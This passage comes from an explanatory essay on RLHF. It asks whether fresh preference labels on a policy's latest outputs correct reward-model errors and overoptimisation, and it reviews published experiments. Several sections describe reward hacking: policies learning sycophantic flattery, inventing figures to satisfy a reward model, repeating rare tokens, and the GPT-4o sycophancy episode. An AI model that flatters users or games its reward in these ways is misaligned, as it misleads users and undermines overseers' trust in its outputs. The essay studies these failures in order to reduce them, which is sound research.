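- **Goblins.** From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI has since removed the signal, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.
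- **Flattery.** An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* partly blames a new reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

These cases show what policies did, but not how often reward models make such errors. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, without training a policy. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority choice of three people. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority in about 39% of cases. For vague answers and jargon, the reward models' choices differed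 more than half the time. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, while the reward models clearly favoured them.

Two of the features don't fit this pattern. Reward models gave lists higher scores, but people preferred lists too. The reward models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose them 75–85% of the time. The error of favouring flattery may therefore come partly from the labellers, in which case showing them more examples of flattery might not fix it.

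### What the policy never samples

RL can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. One objection to the approach is therefore that RL mostly amplifies what the reference policy already does occasionally, and may never encounter rare failures.

In the three-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives the flattering answer once in a million samples instead of once in a hundred. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy then gives it only about once in 10,000 samples, and expected true reward ends at about 0.88 instead of −0.55. Training looks successful, but the reward model's error is as large as before, and a labeller who reads 1,000 answers has only about a 9% chance of seeing a flattering answer. A chatbot that answered ten million such questions a day would still give about 1,000 flattering answers a day.

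Shapira and colleagues have a formula for this effect. If the reference policy shows a behaviour with probability p, the change in that probability is

p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the behaviour − average weight without it) / Z

where the weight of an output is exp(r/β) and Z is the average weight of all the outputs. When p is tiny, so is the change, unless the difference in weight is enormous.

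With a small enough β, even a once-in-a-million output can become common at the mathematical optimum. But in real training, the output must be sampled before it can be reinforced. If a run draws 100,000 samples and nothing else makes the output more likely, there is a 90% chance that it never appears.

Even when the initial policy rarely produces an answer that exposes a reward-model error, RL can often make that answer more likely by reinforcing parts of it. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of RL starts from where the previous one ended. Suppose an answer can contain three compliments, and the reference policy includes each independently with probability 1/100. All three appear together once in a million answers. If the reward model gives extra reward for each compliment, RL can reinforce them one at a time. Once each has a probability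 of 1/2, one answer in eight contains all three. Lambert's lecture gives the extreme example of some policies that end up repeating rare tokens, which happen to score well because of quirks in the reward model's training.

This only works if partial versions of the exploit also score well. If the reward model overrated an answer only when all three compliments were present, RL would have no gradual path to it. RL can also miss errors that depend on an unusual prompt. For example, a reward model may strongly favour agreeing with false beliefs, but the policy has little chance to reveal this if few training prompts contain any.

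The Atari experiments show how narrow the search can be. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress, even though they kept receiving labels on their latest behaviour. They never got far enough into either game for the comparisons to be informative. Human demonstrations helped because they took the agents to parts of the game they wouldn't have reached alone. Bad behaviour that takes a long, unrewarded series of steps would presumably be just as hard to find as the good behaviour these agents missed.

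The outputs of a trained policy are a good place to look for the reward-model errors that currently harm that policy most. They are much weaker evidence that the reward model is sound elsewhere, because a policy may find other errors if the developer starts from a different model, trains for longer or adds new kinds of prompts. Tests like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, who wrote the suspicious outputs on purpose, can find some of these errors before any policy does, but only the ones someone has thought to test for.

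## How new labels on the policy's outputs repair the reward model

After a policy finds an output that the reward model overrates, people's judgments still have to change the reward model, and the changed reward model has to change the policy. Premise 4 is that these changes remove the error without creating an equally large one elsewhere. Whether they do depends partly on how the developer runs the loop.

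### From a continuous loop to batches

In the 2017 version, Christiano and colleagues kept retraining the reward predictors while the agent trained, so they chose RL algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. On the robotics tasks they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, because an agent that has settled into one routine may never try alternatives that a revised reward model would score higher.

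Christiano and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start of training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, and the labelling rate then fell to half its initial value after 2 million frames. This schedule was a compromise between having a decent reward model early and saving some labels for the new situations the agent would reach later. In the Atari games, they trained the predictors on only the latest 3,000 labels, though a full run used 5,500, so that new labels would keep enough weight as the total grew.

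Ziegler and colleagues brought the continuous loop to language models and gave it an explicit schedule. The policy trained for 2 million episodes, and before episode n the developers wanted to have

labels = initial labels + (total labels − initial labels) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Three quarters of the additional labels were due by halfway through training, and only 1% were scheduled for the last tenth of the run. If labels fell behind schedule, policy training paused until they arrived. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that the labellers stayed busy.

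The reward model was trained once before RL began and another 19 times during the run. Each time, it started again from the original language model and made a single pass through all the labels so far. The retrainings were evenly spaced by number of labels, and labels arrived faster early on, so about half of the retrainings fell in the first 29% of the run. This schedule suits a policy that changes most at the start, but it is less suited to correcting overoptimisation, which tends to get worse late in training, when few new labels are coming in.

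The continuous loop gave Ziegler and colleagues their best summaries, but they advised against using it again. Labelling, reward modelling and RL ran as one distributed system, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to a fixed dataset to debug. Quality control suffered most, because they often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had ended. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels.

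Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead of in a continuous loop, in rounds like those that Bai and colleagues later used. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, and is then retrained from scratch on all the labels so far, including a new batch on the latest policy's outputs. This leaves as much time as necessary to check the quality of each batch. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that batches worked about as well as a continuous loop.

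In a continuous loop, new labels can correct an error while the policy is only starting to exploit it, whereas in a batched loop the policy can exploit a frozen reward model for a whole round. That exploitation gives labellers many more examples of the error, and it does little harm if the developer uses that round's policy only to collect data.

### What retraining does in the three-answer example

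Recall the user who asks whether the budget in a business plan adds up. The policy can give a plain, a good or a flattering answer, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −2, but the reward model gives the flattering answer a 3. Suppose that people compare 100 random pairs of answers. The kinds of pair they see depend on which policy wrote the answers:

| Pair | From the reference policy | From the policy trained at β = 0.5 |
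|---|---|---|
| Flattering and good | 1 | 44 |
| Flattering and plain | 1 | 6 |
| Good and plain | 49 | 5 |
| Two of the same kind | 49 | 45 |

Only comparisons between a flattering answer and another kind of answer can correct the flattering answer's score. The reference policy produces about 2 such pairs, and the trained policy produces about 50. The old reward model predicts that the flattering answer will win about 44 of those 50, but if people choose according to the true rewards, it wins about 3.

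Retraining on these choices should lower the flattering answer's score from 3 towards −2. If it reaches −2, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives the good answer 88% of the time and the plain answer 12% of the time, and almost never flatters. Expected true reward then rises from −0.55 to 0.88. If the score fell only to 1, the same as the good answer's, expected true reward would still be 0.83, because training would no longer make flattery more common relative to the good answer.

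One reason to keep the old labels is that only 5 of the new pairs compare a good answer with a plain one, against 49 of the old pairs. A reward model retrained on the new pairs alone would learn to penalize flattery, but it would have far fewer examples showing that finding the mistake is better than giving a useless answer.

The second half of premise 4, that no equal error appears elsewhere, is harder to satisfy. Suppose the reference policy gives a fourth kind of answer once in 10,000 samples, and this kind invents a figure to make the budget balance. As with flattery, its true reward is −2 but the reward model gives it a 3. In the first round it makes up only about 0.5% of the trained policy's answers, so about 1 pair in 100 compares it with another kind of answer, and one label may not be enough to correct its score.

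If retraining corrects the reward model's error on flattery but not its error on the invented figure, the next policy trained at β = 0.5 still does well, with an expected true reward of 0.85. But the developer may now trust the reward model more and lower β to 0.25. The policy then invents a figure 37% of the time, and expected true reward drops to −0.13. Another round of labeling would probably correct this error too. Repeated labeling and retraining therefore tends to correct errors in the order in which policies exploit them, and lowering β after each repair can lead the policy to exploit the next one.

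### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the gap between proxy and true reward over repeated rounds, using a gold reward model in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model supplied the preference labels. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four. They set the KL penalty very low, at β = 0.0001, so it did little to keep the policies from overoptimising.

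The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from one round to the next when Wolf and colleagues pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from the original model each round. Gold reward at a given KL divergence also rose. After one round, gold reward dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range however they combined the labels, as long as the policy restarted from the original model.

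Two hundred nats is very far from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in their story tasks, although their continuations were 24 tokens long and the answers here could run to 256. A careful developer might stop long before the collapse, so the gains at more moderate divergences probably matter more in practice. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats.

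Average rewards can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most to RL. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the distribution of gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. In every round, the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved well past the outputs in the latest labels, and it rose fastest in the first round. (The measure is imperfect, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores and still disagree about which outputs deserve the high ones.)

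The size of the benefit depended on three choices.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to choose the reward model's training labels: pooling the labels from all rounds, using only the latest round's, and sampling from every round so that the training set stayed the same size. Pooling worked best and was already ahead by the second round. Sampling was slightly better than using the latest labels alone. Making sure each prompt appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

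The policy can train against the newest reward model or a combination of all of them. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With the 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the newest one. With the larger models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved a lot, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the labels. Both methods run every reward model during RL, which takes more memory and computation each round.

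Restarting the policy from the original model each round, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most robust choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. Once a policy trained this way had overoptimised for a second time, it did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

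The result about starting points is surprising if one considers only the formula for the optimal policy. In the three-answer example, suppose the developer corrects the reward model and continues from the β = 0.5 policy, measuring KL divergence from that policy. The new optimum gives the good answer 98% of the time, and expected true reward is 0.97. Restarting from the reference policy gives an expected true reward of only 0.88, because the policy has to move away from the reference again.

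But the formula assumes that training reaches the optimum. A heavily trained policy produces much less varied outputs, and RL can't reinforce a good answer that the policy has stopped sampling. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to this loss of variety, which Christiano and colleagues had tried to prevent with their bonus. Restarting avoids the loss but discards whatever useful progress the previous policy had made.

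Gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four under every combination of choices. More rounds might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to a theory of what happens when a model's predictions change the data it will later train on. In this theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, labelling the policy's outputs and retraining the reward model produces the same reward model again. The theory guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model only under certain conditions, including that small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. RL generally breaks this condition. At β = 0.5, for example, raising one answer's score by one point multiplies its odds against every other answer by about 7.

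Like other experiments with a gold reward model, this one assumes premise 3. Given that assumption, the results support the first half of premise 4 well. On the second half, they show that the remaining errors were smaller than the original ones, at least among the outputs these small policies explored.

### How much of the gain is simply more data

By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the first-round model had trained on 1,000. Any four-fold increase in data might have helped. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, so pooling may have increased the data from too little to just enough. Wolf and colleagues also describe the advantage of pooling as an effect of scale.

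But more data can't explain all of the improvement. Some runs trained each reward model on only the latest labels, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, so no reward model was trained on more than one round's worth of data. These runs still did much better than the first round, and the difference was which policies wrote the outputs.

Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 pairs that all came from the original model, so we don't know how much of pooling's advantage over the fixed-size runs comes from having more labels and how much from having fresh ones. If such a reward model did as well as the pooled one, the advantage would come from quantity, but if it did no better than the first-round model, the advantage would depend on the labels being fresh.

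In the three-answer example, the answer depends on which error one wants to correct. A developer who wanted 50 pairs that set flattery against something else could get them from the reference policy, but it would take about 2,500 labels instead of 100. Fresh labels are 25 times as efficient for this purpose. For learning that a good answer beats a plain one, the old distribution is about nine times as efficient. More data of the old kind is therefore a slow substitute for fresh feedback when the error is rare under the reference policy, and a perfectly good one when it is common. (It may be no substitute at all if the reward model is too simple, like the straight line fitted to summary length.)

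Some of the benefit may not need new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but weights each one. The weight is the probability that the current policy would produce that pair of outputs, divided by the probability that the original model would. The method used no additional labels or samples for the reward model, and it produced better policies than standard PPO in tests on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

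In the example, a pair with one flattering and one good answer would count about 45 times as much as before. The weighting emphasizes the old labels that matter now but adds no new ones, so 100 old labels would still include only about two that compare a flattering answer with another kind. If a labeller misclicked on one of those, the weighting would magnify the mistake too.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports results for DIAL, a method that keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's outputs during PPO while using preference labels only from older outputs. Training was faster than with a frozen reward model, and the policy earned more true reward on a separate evaluation set. So when a reward model improves after retraining on new labels, part of the improvement may come from fitting the model to the outputs it now has to score, rather than from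 the labels themselves.

### Repeated feedback in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Large developers adopted the batched loop and ran it at a far larger scale than academic experiments. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) gives one of the fullest public accounts. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, and said which answer was better and by how much. Their labels arrived in 14 weekly batches and totaled more than a million comparisons. Meta used them to train progressively better reward models and five successive versions of the chat model.

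Before each round of tuning, Meta's researchers collected new preference labels on outputs from the latest versions of the model, and they give premise 1 as the reason. They also included outputs from the previous version during annotation, so the same labels also compared the old model with the new one.

Meta trained its reward models on public preference datasets as well as new labels. It had used the public data to start training its first reward models, and kept using it after finding that it did no harm. The researchers thought this variety might even make the reward model harder to exploit.

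The policy needed old data too. Until the fourth version, Meta trained it by rejection sampling, in which the policy wrote several answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. The third version was trained only on the second version's samples, and it was worse than earlier versions at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions and reported a considerable improvement, but gave no figures. Wolf and colleagues pooled labels for the reward model rather than samples for the policy, but in both cases training on the latest round alone gave worse results.

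Meta also checked for overoptimisation by comparing its reward models with a more general one trained on public data. It found no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This is weak evidence for premise 4, because Meta had no version trained without the updates to compare with, and the check relied on another reward model.

Other results in the same report give some reason for caution. Meta's reward models favoured Llama 2 over ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did as a judge, though GPT-4 still preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time. In a separate human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which makes the two roughly equal. The evaluations used different prompts, so these figures don't measure overoptimisation directly. But the reward models gave Llama 2 the most favourable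 result of the three, as one would expect if the policy had learned to score well on them in particular.

As the chat model improved, annotators also found more pairs hard to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with them on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. This may be one reason later rounds bring smaller gains, even when people do the labelling.

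*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six similar rounds, with some refinements. Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved and focused them on areas where it lagged. Annotators could edit the better answer to improve it further, so some prompts had three ranked answers. Meta discarded pairs whose answers were similar in quality.

It also trained the reward model on the preference data from every round, but used only the latest batches for DPO. The report describes no experiment on this choice in its account of the data, but the choice makes sense. A reward model should still recognise an old fault if a later policy drifts back to it. DPO changes the probabilities of the particular outputs in its dataset, which is less useful for outputs the current policy would hardly ever produce.

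Meta fixed some problems without the labellers. It noticed that its early model-generated training data contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, and used simple rules to remove or rebalance them. Each round also added new examples for supervised fine-tuning. The steady improvement of the Llama models therefore shows that the whole process works, but not how much the retrained reward models contributed.

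### Matching the data to the latest checkpoint

Lambert's textbook describes two main challenges in collecting preference data, which are the need to get it from the model being trained and the cost and operational complexity of collecting it. Lambert reasons that different models write differently, so comparisons between outputs of a model closely related to the one being trained are more reliable in the areas where optimisation will push hardest.

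Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely than RL researchers do, counting any preference data that comes from the current family of models, such as the checkpoint from the previous training stage. By this definition, even the first batch in a one-pass pipeline is on-policy, since it comes from the supervised model that RL starts with. The argument for repeated feedback requires a stricter definition, because the errors that matter appear only after RL has changed the policy.

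Lambert also admits that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". He points to the several rounds of training behind Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, and cites one paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test of reward-model accuracy and checks whether high scores on it lead to better policies.

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark generally predicted the quality of the answers it picked out of 16, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For PPO, the researchers started from one 8-billion-parameter supervised model and trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy was a poor guide to how good these policies became. Most reward models with middling or better scores led to about equally good policies, but some of the highest-scoring ones barely helped. Those had been trained from a different starting model than the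 policy, or on a different set of prompts. A different starting model hurt most, even though the mismatched models were closely related, with the same tokenizer and the same underlying Llama base.

This supports matching the reward model to the policy, but the experiment didn't compare labels on a policy's latest outputs with labels on its earlier ones. It varied the model from which the reward model was initialized, and the reward model's prompts. The finding about initialization fits a precaution in *Llama 2* that requires no new labels. Meta built its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge and be less likely to reward invented facts.

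Keeping human data close to the latest checkpoint is also hard in practice. In Lambert's description, a small contract with a labelling company might cost about $500,000 and deliver data weekly for six weeks. The developer uses the first batches largely to calibrate the instructions and may discard much of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improving its model. If the training pipeline isn't ready by then, labels keep arriving on outputs from models the team no longer trusts. The team may not be able to postpone the work, because labelling companies schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead.

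So when a round begins and ends often depends on the contract rather than on the policy's KL divergence. Many newer teams avoid the problem by using AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model. Outside researchers also can't easily study how well rounds of human feedback work. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

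## Does fresh feedback beat a fixed dataset?

The Llama reports can't settle premise 5, because Meta trained no comparison model on a fixed dataset. A fair test would give both models the same number of labels and vary only the source of the labelled outputs. A few experiments come close, and most favour fresh feedback. However, the advantage ranges from none to needing only a tenth as many labels, and several of the experiments used no human labellers.

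### Early labels and the missing KL penalty

The oldest comparison is in the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered, and in one version they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. For these tests a program supplied the labels, choosing whichever clip had the higher true reward. The robotics tasks used 700 labels and averaged five runs, and the Atari games used about 5,500 labels and averaged three. (An appendix gives 5,000 for an Atari version called "pretraining", which seems to be this one, so the label counts were nearly equal.)

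Agents trained only on early comparisons did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since a reward predictor trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and very few scored ones.

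This was a harsh test for a fixed dataset because the outputs came from agents that had barely begun to learn. When developers collect a fixed dataset for a language model, they use outputs from a model that already writes competent answers.

Some readers have also objected, mostly rightly, that the failure might not carry over to ordinary RLHF because the agents had no KL penalty. The agents did get a small bonus for varied behaviour, which in a game with a fixed set of moves is mathematically equivalent to a KL penalty towards choosing moves at random. But increasing the bonus would only have made them play more randomly. Unlike a language model, they started from scratch and had no competent reference policy to stay close to.

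A KL penalty can't fully replace new labels, however. In the three-answer example, with the uncorrected reward model, expected true reward never exceeds about 0.53 at any β. Once new labels have corrected the flattering answer's score, β = 0.5 gives 0.88. The penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the good answer as well as the damage from the error.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the two ways of collecting labels with a KL penalty in place. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. For each dataset, one policy got 60,000 human labels collected throughout training ("online"), and another got 60,000 labels on the original model's outputs only ("offline"). Three people compared the two policies' summaries of each of 1,024 test articles, and the majority decided the winner.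 The online policy won 64% to 36% on TL;DR and 65% to 35% on CNN/Daily Mail.

So adding a KL penalty didn't make fresh labels redundant, but the penalty was weak. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's outputs, and set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At the optimum, if one summary's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 22,000 for news articles and about 300 trillion for Reddit posts. A stricter penalty might have narrowed the gap by keeping the offline policy closer to the outputs its reward model had learned from.

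The story-continuation tasks give this idea some support. For these tasks, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the policy at 6 to 10 nats. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied 50–50 on cheerful stories, and the online policy won only 52–48 on descriptive ones.

But I think a more likely explanation for the tie is that the reward model was already good enough. Offline policies trained on 20,000 labels beat those trained on 5,000 by only 52–48 and 53–47. If four times as many labels barely help, there isn't much left for fresher labels to improve. Ziegler and colleagues also suggest the tie may be due to how little data these tasks need, since earlier work had shown that a pretrained model can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

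### How firm the human comparisons are

With 1,024 articles, the sampling error on a 64% win rate is about 1.5 percentage points. Training adds more uncertainty because two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies, and Ziegler and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat runs that needed human labels.

Other results in the same paper suggest how much chance affects these win rates. On TL;DR, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. On CNN/Daily Mail, the policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 15,000 only 47% of the time. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can probably move a win rate by 10 points or so. The advantage of online labels was somewhat larger, at 14 or 15 points above an even split on both datasets, but it wasn't overwhelming.

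The paper's introduction reports that labellers preferred the online TL;DR policy 71% of the time, but its detailed results give 64%. The lower figure is safer to use because the paper describes how the researchers measured it.

ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, gives weaker support. The online policy averaged 28.7 across three versions of ROUGE on CNN/Daily Mail and the offline policy averaged 25.6, but on TL;DR they were almost level, at 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the CNN/Daily Mail gap may be "largely noise". An online policy with only 15,000 labels scored 29.6 on that dataset, higher than the one with 60,000, which suggests their caution is justified.

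The researchers noticed that the offline summaries were often inaccurate. The online ones were usually accurate, but largely because they copied whole sentences, which the labellers liked. The people who judged the final summaries came from the same labelling company and followed the same instructions as those whose labels trained the reward model, so their votes show that fresh labels helped the policy satisfy these labellers, which may not be the same as writing better summaries.

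The comparison was unfair to the fixed dataset in one respect. Ziegler and colleagues had expected to need online labels, so they had the labelling company set up its system for very fast turnaround, and they collected the offline labels through the same system. A developer who collects labels once can normally take time to check their quality, but the offline policy didn't get this benefit. The experiment therefore compares the methods with equal numbers of labels, but doesn't show how well each could do on the same budget.

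#### Equal amounts of data at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues used a much larger model, with 52 billion parameters, and open-ended conversations instead of summaries. They had reason to expect limited gains from their fixed dataset. They had split it in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores.

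They then ran their loop in roughly weekly rounds, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the fixed dataset. The follow-up experiment, which removed the iterated models' advantages in data and settings, covered only helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their base dataset, which came mostly from models that had not been through RL. They trained another on an equal-sized mixture with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

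- the base dataset
- outputs chosen by rejection sampling with an early reward model
- outputs of policies from the weekly loop

Each reward model then trained a policy with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred those from the mixture.

This test is the best evidence from human labellers on a large chatbot. A third of the mixture was the same kind of data as the base dataset, so the test probably understates what fresh labels can do. Since the mixture and the base dataset were the same size, the mixture must have been more useful per label.

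The reason for the gain is less clear. Only a third of the mixture came from RL-trained policies, and another third came from rejection sampling, so the gain may have come from having more good answers in the data rather than from RL exposing the reward model's errors. The prompts also differed, because Bai and colleagues took the RL prompts from each dataset separately, and crowdworkers may well have had different conversations with the better models. The experiment used data from earlier rounds of the loop in a single new round of training, and the policy trained on the mixture never had its own outputs labelled.

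Fresh weekly labels seem to have improved the policies without making the reward model fully reliable on their outputs. Bai and colleagues report that their online models improved substantially during RL, but that crowdworkers' ratings of them didn't match the reward models' predictions. They attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

Outside researchers would struggle to check the Claude and Llama 2 results. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, but *RLHF Workflow* notes that the data, models and training details behind the results are not fully available.

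### When an AI judge supplies the labels

AI judges make fresh feedback cheap enough to collect at every step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used such feedback to train a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 with DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two responses to a prompt, the large version of PaLM 2 judged which was better, and a DPO update followed immediately. They compared this policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset of human preferences.

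Human raters who compared the best version of each policy strongly favoured fresh feedback:

| Task | Fresh AI feedback wins | Tie | Fixed human data wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

Fresh feedback also helped IPO and SLiC, two methods similar to DPO but with different loss functions. On the summaries, their fresh-feedback versions won 65% and 71% of comparisons against their fixed-data versions and lost 4% and 2%. The policies trained with fresh feedback also wrote longer responses, which raters often like. But when Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length, those from fresh feedback still got higher ratings than others of similar length.

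These are large margins, but three things changed at once: the policy learned from its own samples instead of old ones, a large language model replaced the human labellers, and the number of labels rose enormously. Guo and colleagues estimate that 2,000 training steps require about 256,000 samples. On summaries, the policy with fresh feedback overtook the one trained on the fixed dataset after about 4,000 steps, according to an AI evaluator. By then the labelling model must have compared about half a million pairs, which is more than anyone could collect from people for an experiment like this.

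The result depended heavily on the quality of the judge. When the judge was the same size as the policy, the policy trained with fresh feedback won 36% of comparisons with the one trained on fixed human data, according to the AI evaluator. With a medium-sized judge it won 47%, and with the large one 82%. Human raters saw less difference between the policy trained with the smallest judge and the one trained on the fixed dataset, giving them average quality scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. On this task, fresh labels from a weak judge were no better than old labels from people, even though there were far more of them.

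A weak judge can still be useful. On the helpfulness task, Guo and colleagues used the smallest model to judge a larger policy, which then won 59% of comparisons with a counterpart trained on a fixed dataset. They point out that judging which of two answers is better is easier than writing a good one.

One of their side experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh labels. They ran two versions of DPO on the policy's own samples. In one, a large PaLM 2 model judged each new pair directly. In the other, the judge was a frozen reward model trained on feedback from the same PaLM 2 model. The version with the frozen reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the other. The frozen model could only extrapolate from older outputs, which probably accounts for much of the gap. But it may also have been a less capable judge to begin with, so this experiment doesn't fully isolate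 freshness either.

#### What the labels contain

Labels can carry more information than a choice between two outputs. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written gradings from a strong model as a stand-in for scarce human expertise. In one setting, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them. The reward model was a copy of the policy's base model that learned to imitate the expert's gradings.

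Ye and Benton measured success against a policy trained with the expert's score for every output, which took roughly 100,000 gradings. This training raised the expert's scores of the policy's outputs by 39 points out of 100 on stories and 18 on plans. Training against the weaker model without teaching it from the expert recovered 8% of the gain on stories and 39% of the gain on plans before the policy began to overoptimise.

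Repeatedly fine-tuning the reward model on full written gradings of the latest outputs did far better. On stories, it recovered the whole gain with about a third as many gradings, or about 80% of the gain with as few as a twentieth as many. On plans, it recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many. Comments alone worked as well as comments and scores together.

Ye and Benton found that a modest number of repeated gradings can replace grading every output. This doesn't show that fresh gradings beat old ones, because they didn't train a policy on the same number of gradings collected at the start. They also ran each method only once or twice, and no people were involved.

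Ye and Benton's results with ordinary numerical rewards are more revealing for premise 5. They trained a reward model to predict only the expert's score, using 20,000 initial gradings and 10,000 more per round, as much data as their most heavily trained model received. After each update, its scores matched the expert's much more closely on the policy's current outputs, but the policy still overoptimised against it within 200 steps. Reward models that learned from the full written gradings resisted overoptimisation for much longer.

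So fresh labels can correct a reward model's current errors without making it much harder to exploit. Part of the problem may have been that training continued from the latest policy after each update, which Wolf and colleagues found to be the worst choice in their experiments. Ye and Benton themselves found overoptimisation difficult to reverse.

They also tried putting the expert's guidance in the reward model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. On stories, rubrics revised over four rounds recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 gradings. Most of the improvement came in the first round, so new feedback isn't enough if the reward model can't use it.

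### Ten times fewer labels, with a simulated labeller

The largest measured advantage for fresh feedback comes from a March 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They simulated human raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of responses, the simulator scored both, converted the scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and sampled a choice according to that probability.

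They compared four methods:

1. **Offline RLHF.** This is the textbook pipeline, in which the initial model writes all the labelled responses.
2. **Periodic RLHF.** This is iterated RLHF in rounds of 25,600 choices. The reward model trains on all the labels so far, and both models restart from their initial parameters each round.
3. **Online RLHF.** After every 64 choices, the developer adjusts the existing reward model and policy slightly, without restarting either.
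4. **Information-directed exploration.** This works like online RLHF, but the reward model also estimates its own uncertainty. The simulator labels the pair of responses whose outcome the reward model is least sure about.

To measure performance, Asghari and colleagues had each policy and the initial model answer 1,000 new prompts, and took the average probability that the simulator would prefer the policy's response. All three methods with fresh feedback did much better than offline RLHF. Information-directed exploration did best, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

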